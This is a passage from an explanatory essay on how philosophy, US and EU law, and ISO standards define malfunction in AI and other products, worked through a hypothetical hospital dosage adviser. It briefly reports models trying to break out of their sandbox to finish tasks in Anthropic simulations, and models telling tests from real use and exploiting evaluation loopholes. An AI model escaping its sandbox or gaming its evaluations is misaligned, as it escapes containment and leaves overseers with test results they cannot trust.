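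Fourie allows that other instrumental goals arise by accident, when separate causes happen to coincide. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. The open internet connection and the models' persistence might have coincided in a similar way. Fourie concludes that developers can't remove instrumental goals the way they would remove a bug, and should instead manage them, for example by limiting how far ahead a system plans or what actions it can take.

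This is good advice, and it doesn't excuse harmful behaviour. It also explains why forbidding one harmful shortcut may only lead a system to find another. But a behaviour can follow from a system's structure and still be a malfunction. The cooker that scorched kitchen floors did so as a predictable result of its design, and it was still faulty. Fourie even accepts that an artefact can "malfunction relative to intention" while operating according to its actual structure.

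In some of Anthropic's simulations, a model could not finish its task without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was supposed to stay. The share of runs in which models tried to cross the boundary ranged from 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to zero for Claude Mythos 5.1. So even when a task can't be finished without a particular step, a model doesn't have to take that step, because it can leave the task unfinished.

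Fourie could reply that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 a different end, to finish the task only if it could do so within the boundary. That description is fair and fits the advice to shape a system's ends. But it also means that the developer could have given the earlier models the same end, so their escape attempts were avoidable in the same sense as the damage to the kitchen floors.

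## How do law and safety standards define malfunction in systems with many uses?

If a cooker scorches kitchen floors, regulators have to decide whether its maker must report the scorching or recall the cooker, and a court may have to decide who pays for the floor. They face these decisions even if the maker argues that the cooker works exactly as designed. Legislators and standards bodies have therefore defined malfunction and several related terms. Their definitions differ mainly in the standard they set for what a product is supposed to do.

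### Medical devices and their labels

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA (2021) reporting rules, a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim in the labelling, and the intended performance is the use for which the maker labels or markets the device. A related rule in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines "device failure" similarly.

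On this definition, a device's function is what its maker has told buyers it will do. Suppose two identical thermometers from different makers both read 0.3 degrees too high. If one maker promised accuracy to within 0.1 degrees and the other to within 0.5, only the first maker's thermometer fails to meet its specification. But a maker can't avoid every malfunction by promising little. A thermometer with no stated accuracy would still malfunction if it gave the same reading for every patient, because its maker sold it for taking temperatures.

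A manufacturer must report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury, even if nobody was hurt. It must also report when a device may already have contributed to such harm, whether the reason was a malfunction, bad design, poor labelling or a user's mistake. The rules list these causes separately, so the agency can learn about a badly designed device without deciding whether bad design is a kind of malfunction, as Baker thinks.

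### A purpose that comes before the product

The European Union's AI Act also relies on what the maker says. The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the Act's definitions, of which these matter most here:

- The *intended purpose* of an AI system is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.
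- *Performance* is the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.
- *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.
- A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunctioning that leads to certain harms, such as a death or serious damage to property.

The provider is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. So the firm that sells the dosage adviser is a provider, even though another company trained the model.

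In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) trace the idea of intended purpose to older European product law. For example, geotextiles, which are fabrics builders use to reinforce or drain the ground, must meet one standard for roads and another for dams. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised. The pony was healthy but too tall for the competitions the buyer wanted to enter it in.

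Boine and Rolnick objected that the Act's first draft, published in 2021, assumed that providers choose a system's purpose before building it. The draft required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, to choose training data suited to the people the system would affect and to test the system against standards suited to its purpose. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had no specific purpose. A geotextile firm can make different fabrics for roads and dams, but a developer that used different data and methods for each use would no longer be making a general-purpose model.

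EU legislators changed their minds several times about how to regulate general-purpose AI systems. In November 2021 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed that these systems had no intended purpose and that selling them should not in itself trigger any duties. This equated having no single purpose with having no purpose at all, but a company that sells one system for translation and programming has given it two purposes. In May 2022 the Council proposed giving providers of these systems most of the duties for high-risk systems, unless the providers explicitly excluded high-risk uses. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers could simply add these exclusions to their terms of use.

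The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that firms can build into many products. It defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. Both definitions depend on what the technology can do, not what its developer intended. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

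As a result, a model has no legal function of its own. The dosage adviser does have one, because the firm that sells it has to state its purpose, and the adviser is judged against that purpose. The developer's main duty is to document the model so that firms like this one can find out whether it suits their purpose.

### Advertising a system for everything

Many companies also offer a general-purpose system directly to the public, usually as a chatbot. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for them to disclaim high-risk uses. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high ...". An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote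 the excluded use. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, calls this effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and notes that many providers mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing.

Suppose a recruiter uses a chatbot to rank job applicants. If the provider has consistently excluded recruitment, the recruiter is misusing the chatbot. If the provider has advertised it for any office task, ranking applicants is part of its intended purpose, even if the model and the ranking are the same. The provider chose the advertisement and shouldn't be able to profit from a use while excluding it in the small print, so the distinction is less arbitrary than it may seem.

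Under the proposal, an advertisement can also give a product a purpose in law without evidence that the product can serve it, which the ICE theory requires. A chatbot advertised for assessing applicants could have that purpose even if it had no ability to assess them, and it would then perform badly by the Act's definition. Recognizing such a purpose in law is sensible, since otherwise the least suitable products would have the fewest obligations.

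Under the guidelines, a firm that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose could also take on a provider's duties, much as a deployer who writes a new use plan becomes a designer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that several AI systems count as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. A firm therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having one system summarise job applications and another score the summaries.

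These draft guidelines would not be binding. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitration institutions objected in July 2026 that the guidelines risked placing duties on the wrong parties.

### Incidents and malfunctions

The AI Act uses the word "malfunctioning" in its definition of a serious incident but does not define it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) suggests that an AI system malfunctions in either of two situations:

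- one of its functions does not perform as intended;
- the system does not achieve the performance that its provider stated in the technical documentation, for its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Judging a system by its stated performance and judging it by the guidance's examples can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a provider states that a system classifies 95 per cent of cases correctly, and it misclassifies 50 cases out of 1,000. The system has performed exactly as stated, but the guidance lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents or malfunctions, so each of the 50 errors might count as one. Philosophers who distinguish a missile's single miss from an inability to hit its target would object to counting each error this way.

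The broad definition causes few problems in practice, because providers only have to report incidents that lead to serious harm. If an AI system contributes to a death, the authorities have good reason to investigate even if its error rate was no higher than promised. A more serious weakness is that providers don't have to report near misses. If a system for sorting emergency calls labels a heart attack as trivial and a dispatcher notices in time, the provider need not report it because no serious harm followed. The FDA would want to know about a comparable malfunction in a medical device.

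The definition surprisingly includes foreseeable misuse, although failure in a use that nobody intended is not usually a malfunction. Including it makes most sense as a requirement that systems handle predictable mistakes safely, for example by warning a police officer who submits a blurred photograph. The draft excludes harm caused by use that is both wrong and unexpected.

Harm can also be indirect. In one of the guidance's examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. The provider usually has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is especially relevant to hosted models, because a developer can replace a faulty version overnight and leave investigators unable to test it.

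### Functions, dangers and new dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", a part whose presence can make an AI system high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider determines that purpose. Software intended only for convenience or efficiency does not have a safety function.

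An AI system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. Suppose software controls a lift, and a fault could make the lift move while its doors are open. The software's function is to save energy, and protecting passengers is a constraint on how it should do so. The amended law covers both the function and the constraint, so it does not treat a component as harmless just because its maker had a harmless aim.

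The amendments also ban certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not market a system if producing such material is its intended purpose, or if the system's design, training or capabilities make this a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the law even if it intended the system only for posters and birthday cards, so the law in effect treats the missing safeguard as a design error.

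National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) give the current timetable.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on systems that produce intimate or abusive images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
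| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) had announced that incident reporting would begin in August 2026. That duty concerns high-risk systems, so it will presumably have little effect until the later dates.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

Product liability law determines who compensates people injured by a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law.

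Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the idea that a system malfunctions when it fails to meet a justified expectation, but here the expectation is about safety. A translation service that turns harmless letters into nonsense is useless but not defective in this sense. A product can also be defective even if it does everything its maker promised.

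Courts must consider how the firm presented the product, how people could be expected to use it and what its intended users need. They must also consider any ability the product has to learn after it goes on sale. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. This rule supports judging an old petrol car by what was possible when its makers built it.

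Malfunction can also serve as evidence of a defect. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A chatbot's mistakes are seldom so obvious, because a wrong answer can look like a right one.

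When one firm builds another's component into its product, both may be liable if the component is defective. But the component's maker can avoid liability if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. A model developer could therefore argue that the model was sound and that the dosage firm should not have used it without further checks. The success of that argument would depend partly on what the developer had said about the model's suitability for medicine.

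Another difficulty is that the directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the contents of an e-book. An American court drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app, but not the ideas or expressions within it.

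A chatbot's features are hard to separate from its expression. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, while a particular sentence looks like expression. But a tendency to encourage self-harm is a feature of the system that produces those sentences. Developers mostly influence a chatbot's words by shaping its tendencies, rather than by choosing each word as the author of a book does. It therefore seems reasonable to treat a dangerous tendency as a defect, even if a single reply would be weak evidence of one.

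### Two standards for cars

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for road vehicle hazards caused by malfunction and those caused by insufficient functionality. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, meaning a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even if every part works as designed, because the intended functionality is insufficient.

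Under ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency can lie in the specification, if engineers did not provide for some situation, or in performance, if a sensor or algorithm can't handle it. The insufficiency usually has no effect until the vehicle meets a "triggering condition", such as low sun shining into a camera. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too heavily on an assistance system.

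If a car's trained network fails to recognise a pedestrian in camera images, the cause of the failure largely determines which standard applies.

| Cause of the error | Standard |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changes some of the network's numbers. | ISO 26262 |
| A programming mistake sends the network the wrong part of each image. | ISO 26262 |
| The network works as designed but cannot reliably recognise people at dusk. | ISO 21448, insufficient performance |
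| Engineers assumed that people cross only at marked crossings. | ISO 21448, insufficient specification |

The last row resembles a real accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. The system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

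A system that follows such a design has not malfunctioned by the wording of ISO 26262. Floridi and colleagues would also blame the design. But most people would say that an automated car that can't recognise someone crossing the road is faulty, and it does fail at something such cars are supposed to do. The two standards cover malfunctions and insufficiencies separately because the remedies differ. A spare component can help if a memory chip breaks, but a spare copy of the same network would fail to detect the same pedestrian. To find insufficiencies, engineers have to search for situations that the design handles badly.

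The boundary is less clear for trained networks than for circuits. If engineers forget to include night-time photographs in the training data, the result can count as either a development fault or insufficient performance. ISO's later specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers both, which avoids a gap between the standards but doesn't settle which term is right.

Both standards are easier to apply to cars than to general-purpose models, because a manufacturer can say where and how a car is supposed to drive. A language model's developer can't list every situation in which people will use it. But a hospital could draw up such a list for a dosage adviser, including the drugs it covers and the patients' ages.

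### Malfunction as a kind of risk

The International AI Safety Report uses "malfunction" much more broadly. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both reliability challenges and loss of control, so the category covers anything from an AI system inventing a court case to one escaping human control.

The three categories mainly separate sources of harm. In malicious use, someone sets out to do harm, whereas systemic risks, such as job losses, can arise even if every system works well. "Malfunction" covers much of what remains, namely harm from system behaviour that nobody wanted. These categories are useful for organising a report on risk, but they don't show that every case labelled a malfunction involves a failure of function. Loss of control, like misalignment, may be a failure by the standard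 of what developers intended but not of what training favoured.

The categories can also overlap. When a criminal gets a model to write a fraudulent email that its specification forbids, the criminal is using the model maliciously, and the model is also failing to refuse. Someone who counts the email only as malicious use may overlook a fault that the developer could fix.

Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is a problem for any definition of malfunction that relies on stated performance. A provider might honestly report that a model passed 99 per cent of its safety tests, although the model behaves worse when not being tested. The documentation would then be a poor guide to what the model does and what its users can justifiably expect.

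### One wrong dose under each definition

Suppose the dosage firm promises in its documentation that the adviser will give correct doses in 99 per cent of cases, and the adviser achieves 99.2 per cent. One of its mistakes leads to a child receiving ten times the correct dose and becoming seriously ill. The nurse entered everything correctly, and the right dose was in a published table. The two vehicle standards don't apply to hospital software, but their definitions are useful for comparison.

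| Definition | What the adviser is supposed to do | Verdict on the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Meet the claims in its labelling and perform as intended | Within the claimed accuracy, but arguably a malfunction because its intended use is to give correct doses |
| Draft guidance on the AI Act | Perform its functions as intended and achieve its documented performance | A malfunction on the first test but not on the second |
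| Product Liability Directive | Provide the safety people are entitled to expect | Probably a defect, because a check against the table would have caught the error |
| ISO 26262, by analogy | Behave as its designers intended | Not a malfunction if the design allowed for such errors |
| ISO 21448, by analogy | Be good enough to avoid unreasonable risk | A functional insufficiency |
| International AI Safety Report | Work reliably | A malfunction |

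A hospital can use the 99 per cent figure to estimate how often the adviser is wrong, but the figure doesn't make a tenfold overdose acceptable when a simple check would have prevented it. The case for calling the adviser defective would be much weaker if it had instead missed a rare allergy that nobody had recorded.

The child's illness may also have to be reported under rules other than the AI Act's. If the adviser is a medical device, the draft guidance limits reports under the Act to infringements of fundamental rights, and European medical device law covers other incidents. That law counts undesirable side effects as incidents, as well as user errors caused by a device's ergonomic features. So if the nurse had typed the child's weight in pounds because the screen didn't specify a unit, the mistake could still be an incident. Baker's definition might excuse the adviser because the nurse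 used it incorrectly, but the firm could have prevented the error by printing "kg" beside the box.

If the nurse had asked a general chatbot instead, the verdict would depend much more on what its provider had told the public. The provider could say that the nurse had gone outside the chatbot's intended purpose if it had consistently excluded medical dosing, but not if it had advertised the chatbot to hospitals. Even when the provider excludes medical dosing, this misuse is easy to foresee.
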